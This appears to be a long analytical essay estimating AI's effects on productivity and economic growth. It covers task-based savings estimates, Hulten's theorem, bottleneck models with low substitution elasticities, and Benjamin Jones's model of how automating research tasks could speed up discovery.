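Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* is based on records of how people work with Claude models rather than on earlier experiments. Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimated how long each task had taken and how long it would have taken without AI. The average time saving was about 80%. Anthropic matched the conversations to O*NET's list of tasks, weighted each task by its share of national wages, and assumed that every US employer would adopt the current models within ten years. This gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of growth a year in labour productivity, or output per hour of work. The gain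 in TFP is about 1.1 points a year, roughly fifteen times Acemoglu's figure.

Most of the gap between Anthropic's and Acemoglu's estimates comes from the saving per task. Anthropic measures each saving as the logarithm of the speed-up, so a task that takes a fifth of the time counts as 1.61 rather than 0.80. The 1.61 is about six times Acemoglu's figure of 0.27. The share of work that AI affects matters less. Anthropic's total implies that AI speeds up tasks worth roughly 11% of all wages, compared with 4.6% of the economy's tasks in Acemoglu's estimate.

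The estimated saving of 80% may well be too high. When Claude estimated the length of 1,000 software tasks from short descriptions, its ranking matched the actual times almost as well as the developers' own estimates did, but a conversation doesn't show how long somebody spent checking or correcting the result afterwards. Anthropic notes that randomised trials have found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that one found a loss of time. If the average saving were 40%, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.6.

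Anthropic redid the calculation in January 2026 with a larger sample. Multiplying each saving by Claude's success rate on that kind of task cut the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year. For requests that businesses send to Claude through their own software, the gain was 1.0 percentage points.

The 1.8-point estimate counts only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations. According to a footnote to the same calculation, including tasks that appeared as few as 15 times raises the estimate to about 5 points a year. Only this higher estimate would plausibly lift TFP growth to three times its historical average, the lower end of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold. However, it relies on as few as 15 conversations about a task to infer how fast everyone who does that task could work.

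More detailed versions of the sum give results between the extremes. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) study 65 US industries and find that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth. The gains are largest in knowledge-intensive services and smallest in manual work. The speed of adoption also matters a good deal. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies* compares slow, medium and fast adoption, and finds that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in countries such as the United States and Britain.

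### The gain from automating office support

These estimates cover AI's effects on all kinds of work. To find the part that comes from office support, we need office support's share of the wage bill, which is the total employers pay in wages.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports 6.4 million construction jobs in May 2025, or 4.1% of US employment, which implies a total of about 156 million jobs. The survey excludes self-employed people. Office and administrative support accounted for 17.7 million of those jobs, or 11.3%, according to *Office & Administrative Support Jobs & Salaries by State (2025)* from America by Numbers, a website that republishes the Bureau's data.

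In May 2024 the mean wage in office support was $50,160, as Salary by Occupation's *Office and Administrative Support Occupations* reports from the same survey, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics gives $67,920 for all occupations. Office workers therefore earned about 74% of the average, and this ratio is unlikely to have changed much in a year. Their share of the wage bill is:

*11.3% × 0.74 ≈ 8.4%*

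With a labour share of 0.6, wages for office support come to about 5% of GDP. By Hulten's theorem, the gain in TFP is this 5% multiplied by the fraction of those wages that automation saves.

| Saving on office-support labour | One-off gain in TFP | Extra TFP growth per year over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5% | 0.15 points |
| 80% | 4.0% | 0.40 points |

The lower saving is close to what the customer-service study found once workers had used their AI tool for a few months. The higher one is close to Anthropic's estimate of 87% for writing invoices, memos and similar documents, which again leaves out the time spent checking them afterwards. An average of 80% across all office support would be remarkable, because the group includes postal workers and couriers as well as secretaries. The table also leaves out the cost of the AI.

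The calculation leaves out the office work done by people in other jobs. Managers answer e-mails, nurses fill in forms, and teachers arrange meetings with parents. Suppose this takes up a tenth of all other paid time. Office tasks would then account for about 17.6% of the wage bill instead of 8.4%, and a saving of 80% would raise TFP by about 8.4%, or a little over 0.8 points a year for ten years. This effect is much larger, and would nearly double TFP growth from a starting rate of about 1%. After ten years, the extra growth would stop unless AI produced further savings.

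### The automation that faster growth requires

We can also start with a growth rate and ask how much work AI would have to automate to produce it:

*share of GDP to automate each year = extra TFP growth ÷ saving per task*

If AI saves 50% of the cost of each task it takes over, adding 2 percentage points to yearly TFP growth requires automating new tasks each year whose annual wage cost had been 4% of GDP (2% ÷ 0.5). That equals the pay of about 10 million people on average US wages. At that rate, office support tasks would run out in about fifteen months.

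The extra 2 points would raise TFP growth from 1.2% to 3.2% a year, which is still slightly less than triple the starting rate. The table shows how soon automation at this pace would cover all paid work, if wages make up 60% of GDP and no new tasks appear.

| Saving per task | Tasks to automate each year, share of GDP | Years until no paid work remains |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 4% | 15 |
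| 80% | 2.5% | 24 |

Larger savings make the pace easier to maintain, but automating office work still can't be enough. Each further round of savings on the same tasks also adds less. If AI halves the cost of work worth 4% of GDP, the economy gains 2%. Halving the cost again adds only 1%, because the work already costs half as much.

To add 2 points a year for a decade at a saving of 50%, AI would therefore have to reach tasks worth about 40% of GDP, or two-thirds of all paid work. Those tasks would include much of what managers, nurses, builders and drivers do.

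### Where the method fails

Hulten's theorem is reliable for small changes, but an 80% saving on office work is large. The 4% gain assumes that firms want the same amount of office work as before and use the freed labour elsewhere. If they instead kept as many people on office work and made good use of five times as much of it, the gain would be about 8%. Anthropic's logarithmic calculation corresponds to this second, more generous case. But firms may not need five times as many letters and appointments, and speeding up some tasks adds much less if the remaining ones are strong bottlenecks.

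The sum also leaves out new products and tasks. A plumber who has never employed an assistant spends nothing on one, so the cost share is zero and the sum records no gain. But if AI now answers her phone while she works, she may get more customers. Such gains could be large across millions of small businesses, and nobody can estimate them from existing wages. New tasks can also do harm. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), which compares published forecasts, notes that Acemoglu allows for AI tasks with "negative social value", which make money for a firm but leave society worse off.

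The sum also excludes gains from reorganising work. Aghion and Bunel point out that factories gained little from electricity for about thirty years, because they kept the layout of the water-powered mill, with every machine connected to one central shaft. The large gains came when each machine got its own motor and factories could arrange the machines into assembly lines. An economist who added up only the savings on power would have missed most of these gains. Firms might similarly gain more from redesigning their offices around AI than from giving it an assistant's old tasks.

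Added capital makes the effect on output larger than the effect on TFP. When firms become more productive, investment in them earns a higher return, so they buy more equipment. If capital eventually grows in line with output, a 4% gain in TFP raises output by about 6.7%. Anthropic's figures of 1.8 percentage points for labour productivity and 1.1 for TFP differ for the same reason. The additional output has a cost, because people first have to save and invest the money for the equipment.

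The calculation also treats automation as a single event. In a study of past automation, Jones and Tonetti show that a firm gains nothing from the switch itself if it switches as soon as a machine costs the same as a worker. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in their historical data. If that happened in office support, at 5% of GDP, it would add about 0.15 percentage points to growth in the first year. The contribution would continue past the first decade but shrink as the work became cheaper.

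The most serious omission is research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. The omission matters most for research assistants, whose wages are a tiny share of the economy. Social science research assistants hold about 0.03% of US jobs, so even if AI did all their work for free, the direct saving would be around 0.02% of GDP. The discoveries they contribute to could be worth far more, but that value is not included when only the direct savings are added up.

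Aghion and Bunel leave out research too, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. They treat savings in producing goods and services as raising the level of output, but they expect AI that helps people find new ideas to raise the growth rate permanently, though they don't estimate by how much. AI can already propose millions of new materials, but people still have to test them experimentally before anyone can use them.

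## Why the tasks that remain limit the gain

Once AI makes a large part of the work take almost no time or money, the gain depends mainly on the work that is left. For example, a building firm whose paperwork takes no time can still build only as many houses as its bricklayers can manage.

### Production from many tasks

Economists often model this with a constant-elasticity formula, in which a company or a whole economy combines many tasks into one output:

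*Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙYₙ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

- *Y* is total output.
- *Y₁* to *Yₙ* are the amounts of each task that get done, and *n* is the number of tasks.
- *α₁* to *αₙ* are the weights of the tasks, which add up to 1.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one task can make up for less of another.

If *σ* is above 1, an economy can do without a task as long as it has plenty of the others, but if *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. If *σ* is zero, the tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like the wheels and frame of a bicycle, so the scarcest task limits output.

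Growiec and colleagues use an equation of the same form, with human work and AI work as the two inputs instead of tasks. In the case where unlimited AI could at most double the combined total, the elasticity is 0.5.

The elasticity measures how well one task replaces another, not how well a machine replaces a person at the same task. An AI system might schedule appointments as well as an office assistant does, but more scheduling would still be a poor substitute for bricklaying.

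Jones and Tonetti (2026) set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3 in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. Most studies of how easily capital replaces labour find values below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because those studies also pick up firms switching tasks from people to machines. Spending on computers also suggests that this elasticity is low. The share of US business income that pays for computing fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other tasks, firms would have spent a larger share on it as its price fell.

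### Baumol's cost disease and the O-ring

The economist William Baumol described the same limit in the 1960s. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay by the journalist Arjun Ramani and the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, illustrates it with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. Suppose half the workers produce each, people want the two in fixed proportions, and AI makes writing 100 times faster. Nearly all the writers would move into construction, until 1% of workers wrote and 99% built. The economy would produce 1.98 times as much as before. A further 100-fold speedup in writing would add only about 1%, because few writers would be left to move into construction.

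Baumol's effect is called a cost disease because the slow sector becomes more expensive. His best-known example, with William Bowen, was a Schubert string quartet, which needs as many musicians today as when Schubert wrote it. Musicians' pay has to rise with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to televisions. Ramani and Wang cite Eric Helland and Alex Tabarrok, who explain the rising relative prices of healthcare and education the same way. As people spend a growing share of their income on the slow sectors, those sectors increasingly determine the economy's overall growth rate.

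In Michael Kremer's O-ring theory (1993), named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, the chance of a good result is the product of the chances of doing each step well. If a business trip takes ten bookings and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole trip works out only 35% of the time. If AI raises nine of those chances to 99%, the trip works out 82% of the time, and the booking left to the assistant is the main source of failure. Raising that booking to 99% as well would add eight percentage points, compared with about three and a half before AI improved the others. Automation can therefore make an assistant's remaining work more valuable and the company more dependent on it.

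### What happens as more tasks become free

A small example shows how the gain grows as automation spreads. An economy has 100 equally important tasks, 100 workers, one on each task, and no other inputs. AI then does a fraction *f* of the tasks for free, and the displaced workers spread evenly over the rest.

If AI takes half the tasks, the 100 workers share the other 50, so each of those tasks gets two workers. When tasks cannot substitute for one another at all, output doubles, or in general rises to *1/(1−f)* times its old level. When the elasticity is 0.5, the abundance of the free tasks partly makes up for the scarcity of the others, so output rises by the same factor a second time, to *1/(1−f)²*. For any elasticity below 1, the formula is:

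*new output ÷ old output = (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))*

| Share of tasks that become free | Output if tasks cannot substitute (σ = 0) | Output if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. In the middle column, automating the first ten tasks raises output by 11% of its starting level. Automating the ninety-ninth task alone raises it by fifty times the starting level, because the workers had been split between two tasks and now all work on one.

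Office and administrative support workers earn about 8.4% of US wages. If their work became free and they all found other work, output in this simple economy would rise by 9% with no substitution, or 19% with an elasticity of 0.5. Both figures are higher than the 4% gain in TFP from an 80% saving because here the work costs nothing and labour is the only input. But even a 19% gain, spread over ten years, would add less than 2 percentage points to annual growth.

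The example leaves out several things that would usually make the gain smaller or slower:

- *Capital.* Twice as many bricklayers need twice as much scaffolding, and AI needs data centres.
- *Energy.* AI systems and construction machines run on electricity or fuel, so no task is ever quite free.
- *Demand.* People with 100 times as much income would probably not want 100 times as much of everything. They might spend more on things that still need human workers, or work less.
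- *Retraining.* An office assistant cannot start rewiring houses next week.

The gain depends heavily on whether displaced workers move into the tasks that remain. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the years to 2030, with displaced workers searching for jobs in other occupations. Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the extreme case in which nobody moves into the remaining tasks. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, unlimited output on 90% of tasks then multiplies total output by 10, compared with 100 if workers do move. If tasks can't substitute for one another, total output doesn't rise, because the remaining tasks get done no faster than before.

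### Steady growth despite continuing automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) show why automation need not make growth speed up, even though the last tasks add so much. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) sets out a simple version of the 2019 model, in which machines do some tasks and people do the others. When the share of tasks that need people halves, each remaining task gets twice as much labour, as in the example above. Output then grows at a steady rate if machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and capital is plentiful.

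If the elasticity is 0.5 and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output per worker grows by about 2% a year, roughly the rate in rich countries since the Industrial Revolution. At that pace, half the tasks would still need people after 69 years, and a tenth would after 230. Growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks a year, and enough investment to supply those machines.

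History fits this picture fairly well. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, yet growth did not accelerate. They also estimate that freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated at least 87% of total factor productivity growth since then. Their measure of automation is rough, though, because they asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. Their main estimate is that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did, but that minimum would fall to 0.1 points if the true rate of automation were half the rate implied by ChatGPT's answers.

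### The conditions for a new growth regime

Trammell and Korinek argue that growth will leave its old path only if capital becomes a good enough substitute for labour to drive growth by itself, that is, if the elasticity of substitution between the two rises above 1. The clearest case is full automation, where machines can also build more machines and people no longer limit how much the economy can produce.

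A technical note by Coefficient Giving gives the growth rate in this case:

*growth = (share of output invested × yearly output per unit of capital) − depreciation*

If each dollar's worth of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year, the economy grows 5% a year. That is fast for a rich country but far from explosive. Growth would reach 30% if each dollar's worth of machines produced a dollar a year and the economy invested 35% of its output. Full automation therefore makes explosive growth possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the machines also keep improving, each generation produces more than the last and the growth rate keeps rising.

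Natural resources could replace labour as the limit on growth. Their share of income would then take the place of labour's in the equation linking TFP growth to output growth. Trammell and Korinek put that share below 5%. At 5%, TFP growth of 1.2% a year would give output growth of 24%, instead of the 2% per worker that a labour share of 0.6 gives. But if machines multiplied until land, energy or metals became the scarce inputs, the resource share would rise and growth would slow again.

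The machines also have to be paid for. Wages supply part of the savings that finance investment, so automation could reduce its own funding by reducing wages. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "automation breakaway" as the point at which income from machines and AI can finance further automation without workers' savings. Reaching it depends on who receives the income and how much they save, as well as on what the technology can do.

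Full automation is the clearest route to the new regime, but not the only one. Trammell and Korinek describe a result by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which automation outpaces investment. Machines could do many more tasks than there is capital to equip, so people and machines work on the same tasks, and an extra machine is as good as an extra worker. If this lasted, growth would take off while some tasks still needed people. Rising wages could also lead to full automation without any further breakthrough, because a robot that is too expensive to replace a worker earning $20 an hour may be worth buying to replace one earning $200.

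Pascual Restrepo (2025) questions whether every remaining task holds the economy back. According to Agrawal and colleagues, he separates essential work from accessory work, which the economy can do without. The constant-elasticity model with *σ* below 1 assumes that every task is essential. If some tasks are only accessory, AI could remove the limit on growth while many people still had jobs. For example, greeting visitors, which no AI system can take over from the office assistant today, might be accessory if the company could expand with no one at the front desk, but installing the company's electricity supply would be essential.

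The outlook for pay is less encouraging in Restrepo's model. Wages may converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate what a worker does, and labour's share of income approaches zero even though people keep some economic role. That share can shrink without pay falling in absolute terms, because the rest of the economy could grow faster than pay.

### Slow and explosive futures

Charles Jones has made the most developed forecast based on bottlenecks. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls the tasks that hold back production "weak links" and argues that nearly all of them must be automated before growth speeds up much. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix is worth inverting. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI will probably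 be the most transformative technology of the modern era but expects only modest effects on growth in the medium term. He could therefore call AI "transformative" even if the economy met none of the growth thresholds for decades.

In a March 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures that differ mainly in how quickly machines improve. In both, ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the resulting output funds more research.

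| | Machines improve as they have in US private business | All machines improve as they have in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement of machines over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start of the simulation | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | Nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Outcome | Incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend | Incomes become infinite by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

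No real economy can have infinite income, so the last entry means only that growth accelerates until the model no longer describes a real economy. For the slower future, Jones and Tonetti also compare a case where machines eventually take over all tasks with one where 3% are left to people forever. The growth rates in the two cases look the same for about 75 years and then diverge completely.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that even the faster future is too slow. It gives Jones's fastest scenario as 13% growth in 2040, which suggests that he has since revised the numbers. The blogger agrees with Jones about how bottlenecks work but expects at least 30% growth by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier and the bottlenecks won't last as long.

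### Automating all remote work

Remote work, meaning anything a person could do from home with a computer, includes most of what office assistants and research assistants do, along with much of the work of accountants, programmers and managers. Jones and Tonetti assume that it accounts for half of all pay, or about a third of GDP. They find that if AI did all of it with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by only 18%.

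Their calculation leaves the displaced workers idle. In the right-hand column below, these workers all move into the remaining jobs instead, which doubles the labour there, while the amount of capital stays the same.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if displaced workers stay idle | Output if they all move to other work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
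| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

It is generous to assume that workers can move in this way, because a former accountant would have to nurse or lay pipes as well as the people who already do. Spread over ten years, the gains in the right-hand column would add about 4, 7 or 17 percentage points to annual growth. An extra 4 points would make for an extraordinary decade in a rich country, and an extra 17 would come close to Cotra's threshold. In every case, growth would fall back afterwards unless AI went on to automate physical work too.

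Many writers see wide automation as the main route to large change because of that further step. Jones and Tonetti list Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) and Epoch AI (2025) among the works that raise the possibility of explosive growth once AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. Epoch AI has built GATE, a model of the feedback between AI progress and the economy. Trammell and Korinek describe such models as partly speculative and report that the models predict near-complete automation of research within several years, with rapid growth afterwards. On this view, automating remote work is a stage towards wider automation, because AI that could do all computer-based work might find ways to automate the rest, for example by designing better robots.

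Trammell and Korinek give a second reason to focus on breadth. Automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, because machines could then reproduce themselves, but automating research alone might not, depending on the bottlenecks within research. Agrawal and colleagues draw a similar lesson from a paper by Benjamin Jones, in which AI that covers many tasks speeds up innovation more than AI that excels at a few. An assistant that can do a little of everything could therefore matter more in the long run than a system that only proves theorems.

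Ramani and Wang think it very unlikely that growth could greatly accelerate without progress in handling physical objects, since housing, healthcare, manufacturing and transport all depend on it. They add that AI systems can't learn much practical knowledge from text because it is unwritten, such as what an experienced cook knows that even the most detailed recipe leaves out. Regulation could also keep AI out of other work, even where it performs well. Some of their technical evidence is out of date, including their doubts about whether developers could keep increasing computing power. But better language models alone don't refute their argument about physical work.

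Their most durable objection is that people may want some services to come from a human. Chess computers have beaten the best players for decades, yet people still watch human players. If customers want a teacher, carer or musician to be human, no improvement in AI can automate the task. As everything else becomes cheaper, such services could take up a growing share of spending and slow measured growth, as in Baumol's example of the quartet. However, this limits growth only if people keep spending more on human services instead of switching to cheaper alternatives. Trammell and Korinek point out that people still spend money on horses and sailboats, long after engines replaced them for most purposes, and that this hasn't stopped transport from growing.

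William Nordhaus (2021) looked in economic data for signs that machines were becoming good enough substitutes to drive growth. If they were, he reasoned, information technology should make up a rapidly growing share of capital, capital should receive a growing share of income, and output should grow faster. Trammell and Korinek report that he found little sign of this and that an update to 2025 gives the same result. This is good evidence that such growth had not begun by then. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the gains in a model with bottlenecks come late, and both sides would expect a long period of ordinary growth first.

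### The assumption that divides the two sides

The two sides disagree mainly about whether machines will soon be able to do the last essential tasks, and they can agree on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 in both of their simulations, yet growth reaches 2.5% in 2075 in one and explodes by about 2060 in the other. Bottlenecks, whether weak or strong, seriously limit the gain while any essential task needs a person and disappear once none does.

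We can infer little about the tasks that remain from evidence that AI can handle correspondence, data cleaning and literature searches. That evidence shows progress on the easy tasks, but the argument is about the work of electricians, nurses and the people accountable for decisions.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey points out that Jones and Tonetti's model assumes new ideas improve machines at every task by a common process. Nobody in the model can therefore aim research at the tasks holding the economy back. In reality, a company that automated an important bottleneck could make a fortune, and Coey expects such incentives to direct innovation towards those tasks.

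Incentives of this kind are not new, however. Healthcare and education have been growing more expensive for decades, which already gave inventors a strong reason to make them less dependent on labour, yet both still rely heavily on it. For the optimists to be right about the timing, AI has to make the hard tasks easier to automate, as well as making it more profitable to try.

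## How automating research assistance affects the pace of discovery

Research assistants earn such a small share of national income that getting their work for free would hardly change GDP. But their work helps produce ideas, and any number of people can use the same idea at once. When an office assistant saves an hour, only one company benefits, but if a research assistant helps find a battery material that costs 10% less, every battery maker can use it, even decades after the project ends.

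A small research sector can change the growth rate of a whole economy. Research and development makes up about 3% of economic activity. Suppose it produces all the growth in total factor productivity (TFP), at 1.2% a year, and AI lets the same budget produce ideas 20% faster. If laboratories kept producing ideas at the old rate, they would save a sixth of their budget, a one-time gain of about 0.5% of GDP. If they spent the same amount as before, TFP would grow by 1.44% a year, and after ten years the economy would be about 2.4% more productive than it would otherwise have been. The real effect would be smaller, because some productivity growth comes from better management and other sources outside research.

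Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that most innovations raise productivity growth only until everyone has adopted them. An "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, has a longer effect because it makes research more efficient. Software that searches the literature and analyses data could be another example.

Discoveries still have to reach the firms that could use them. EIG, a US think tank, warns that making researchers more efficient might not bring a productivity boom if something else was holding growth back. One possible obstacle is that ideas now spread more slowly from the most productive firms to the rest.

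### Benjamin Jones's model of research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) works out how much AI could speed up progress in a field. He treats research as a set of tasks, from choosing a question to writing up the results. People can do all of these tasks, and some can also be done by machines, which include microscopes, centrifuges and statistical software as well as AI. A research team with a fixed budget uses a machine for a task only when it gets more done per dollar than a person would.

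Progress then follows this equation:

*dZ/dt = ζ × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)*

- *Z* is the outcome that the research should improve, such as cancer survival or TFP, and *dZ/dt* is how fast it improves.
- *r* is how much of each task gets done.
- *θ* (theta) sets the strength of the bottlenecks. It is below zero, and a lower value means stronger bottlenecks.
- *φ* (phi) determines whether progress becomes easier or harder as *Z* rises.
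- *ζ* (zeta) is a constant that sets the scale.

If *θ* were 1, the equation would take an ordinary average, and doing very well at one task could make up for failing at another. Jones's main case sets *θ* to −1, which gives a harmonic mean, so the result depends mostly on the tasks that go worst. These tasks limit the result as strongly as they would in ordinary production with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5.

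Jones starts from official figures showing that about two-thirds of R&D spending pays for people, which leaves a third for machines, buildings and materials. He also assumes that machines already do half of all research tasks. These numbers imply that machines do those tasks for about a quarter of what people would cost.

When *θ* is −1, his upper limit on the rate of progress is *1/(1 − x)²* times the old rate, where *x* is the share of the original budget that paid for tasks that now cost nothing.

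| Tasks on which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of the original budget | Highest possible rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 1/6 | 1.44 times |
| All the tasks machines already do | 1/3 | 2.25 times |
| These and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| These and 50% of human tasks | 2/3 | 9 times |
| These and 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 225 times |

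The first row may be the most realistic for today's machines, because much of the non-labour budget pays for things like particle accelerators, buildings and electricity, which smarter computers cannot replace. Even without that restriction, unlimited intelligence applied only to the tasks machines already do would slightly more than double the rate of progress, while automating more human tasks would have a much larger effect.

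### A tenfold rise in the rate of progress

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times faster. He takes the number from the Industrial Revolution but applies it to any outcome that research can improve. AI could therefore be transformative for working out the shapes of proteins but have a much smaller effect on cancer survival.

With *θ* at −1, a tenfold rise is possible only if AI takes over at least about 53% of human research tasks, however intelligent it is. Just above that share, the machines would have to be extraordinarily good. Machine productivity would need to rise about a hundredfold if AI took over 60% of human tasks, but only tenfold if it took over 80%.

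Automating every human research task wouldn't be enough either if the machines were no better, on average, than those researchers use now. Progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" would also fall short of Jones's threshold if more than half of human research tasks had to happen outside the data centre.

Jones also thinks that smaller accelerations deserve attention, and suggests the name "economically meaningful AI" for AI that makes progress perhaps 1.2 or 1.5 times as fast. Growth of 2.6% a year instead of 1.8% would make people about 50 times as well off after 150 years, rather than about 15 times. In the first decade, though, the change would not look like an industrial revolution to the people living through it.

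### What the research assistant's tasks add

A research assistant does only some of the tasks that people do in a project. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Benjamin Jones (2026) describes how he writes an economics paper. He starts with a question, looks for data and a method, and perhaps develops a theory. The data often turn out to have a problem, and he has to find another measure. If the findings still hold, he tests them in other ways, makes tables and figures, reviews the literature and writes everything up. An assistant might do the data work, most of the tables and much of the literature review.

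Researchers already give AI many of these tasks. *How AI is transforming researchers' daily work* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey by the publisher Elsevier in which 58% of researchers had used AI for work. Presumably as shares of those who had used AI at all, 61% used it to find and summarise new studies, 51% for literature reviews and 38% for data analysis. The survey doesn't measure how much of the work AI did, so any figure for the assistant's share is an assumption. A quarter of all human research tasks seems reasonable for economics.

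Jones's general formula gives the effect when AI takes over that quarter:

*speedup = (λ^(−b) × s × (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ + ρ(1 − s))^(−1/b)*

Here *λ* is the multiple by which machine productivity rises, *ρ* is the fraction of human tasks that people keep, *γ* is the share of tasks machines did at the start, *s* is the machines' share of the original budget, and *b* is *θ/(θ − 1)*. In this case *ρ* is 0.75, *γ* is 1/2 and *s* is 1/3. When *θ* is −1, *b* is 1/2. If machine productivity doesn't change, *λ* is 1 and the result is:

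*(0.417 + 0.5)^(−2) ≈ 1.19*

Discovery becomes about 1.2 times as fast. If machines also become ten times as productive, the first term falls from 0.417 to 0.132, and discovery becomes about 2.5 times as fast.

The larger figure assumes that every machine in the laboratory, including microscopes, centrifuges and old statistical software, becomes ten times as productive along with the AI assistant, because *λ* applies to all of them. If only the newly automated tasks improve that much, the same model gives 1.35. The table also shows results for weaker bottlenecks, at *θ* = −1/2, where the elasticity between tasks is about 0.67.

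| AI takes over a quarter of human research tasks | θ = −1 | θ = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine productivity unchanged | 1.19 times | 1.30 times |
| Only the newly automated tasks improve tenfold | 1.35 times | 1.51 times |
| All machine tasks improve tenfold | 2.51 times | 3.00 times |
| All machine tasks improve without limit | 4 times | 8 times |

Weaker bottlenecks help most when the machines are very good. They also lower the share of human tasks that AI must take over before a tenfold rise becomes possible, from about half to about 30%. If automated assistance covers only the assistant's own tasks, and those tasks are a quarter of the human work, it is below both thresholds and can't meet Jones's definition.

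The AI systems of late 2026 can do only about three of the research assistant's eleven main tasks unaided. If the assistant's work makes up a quarter of all human research tasks, those three are roughly 7% of the total. With machine productivity unchanged and *θ* at −1, automating them would make discovery about 5% faster. Tasks that AI does with checking would add to this speedup, but a person still spends time on each of them.

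A 1.19-fold speedup in research would raise economy-wide TFP growth from 1.2% to about 1.4% a year and output growth from 3% to about 3.4%. A 2.5-fold speedup would raise TFP growth to about 3% and output growth to about 6%. That TFP growth is still below Brynjolfsson and colleagues' threshold of three times the historical average, which the largest finite speedup in the table would just reach. These figures assume that every field of research speeds up equally and that firms use the discoveries.

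### Evidence for strong bottlenecks

Much depends on the value of *θ*, and the most direct evidence comes from a 2019 study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They estimated how different people's contributions combine into a result in hundreds of fields of science and invention, and found that *θ* was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. But the study measured how well one researcher's strengths make up for another's weaknesses, so applying its estimates to fast machines and slow people requires a further assumption.

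Computing provides further evidence. Jones would need his whole life to invert by hand one of the large matrices in a modern regression, and his computer does it in about a minute. Regression is central to economists' work, yet economics doesn't seem to have advanced ten times faster since statistical software arrived. Economists still lack the right theory for many questions, or data that could settle them. Computers also transformed some of the most important tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the work, according to the economist Bronwyn Hall, whose discussion Jones cites.

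The example is persuasive, although Jones admits that nobody knows how to measure progress in economics. Another possible explanation is that software sped up the work a good deal, but economic questions got harder and offset the gain. Strong bottlenecks and harder questions would produce much the same record of progress, so the example alone can't determine the value of *θ*.

Kremer's O-ring theory provides a simpler test, which is whether one bad step can ruin the whole project. If it can, *θ* has to be zero or lower. Much of a research assistant's work carries this risk, since a miscoded variable can spoil every table that uses it.

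### When ideas get harder to find

Jones's speedups apply at first. Over a longer period, progress may slow again because researchers have already found the easier ideas. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* describes this as progress becoming harder to achieve rather than slowing down. A field can keep up its pace by using more researchers.

In the model, *φ* represents this effect. If *φ* is below 1, a single burst of AI progress raises the growth rate more at first than later. Jones cites evidence that *φ* is below 1 both for the economy and for Moore's Law, the long-running doubling trend in computer chips.

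Suppose, for example, that research effort has to grow three times as fast as productivity to keep productivity growing at a steady 1.2% a year, which means that *φ* is −2. Suppose also that AI permanently makes research 2.5 times as fast in a single step.

| Years after the speedup | TFP growth per year | Productivity compared with no speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | the same |
| 10 | 2.1% | 13% higher |
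| 25 | 1.6% | 24% higher |
| 50 | 1.3% | 31% higher |
| Eventually | 1.2% | 36% higher |

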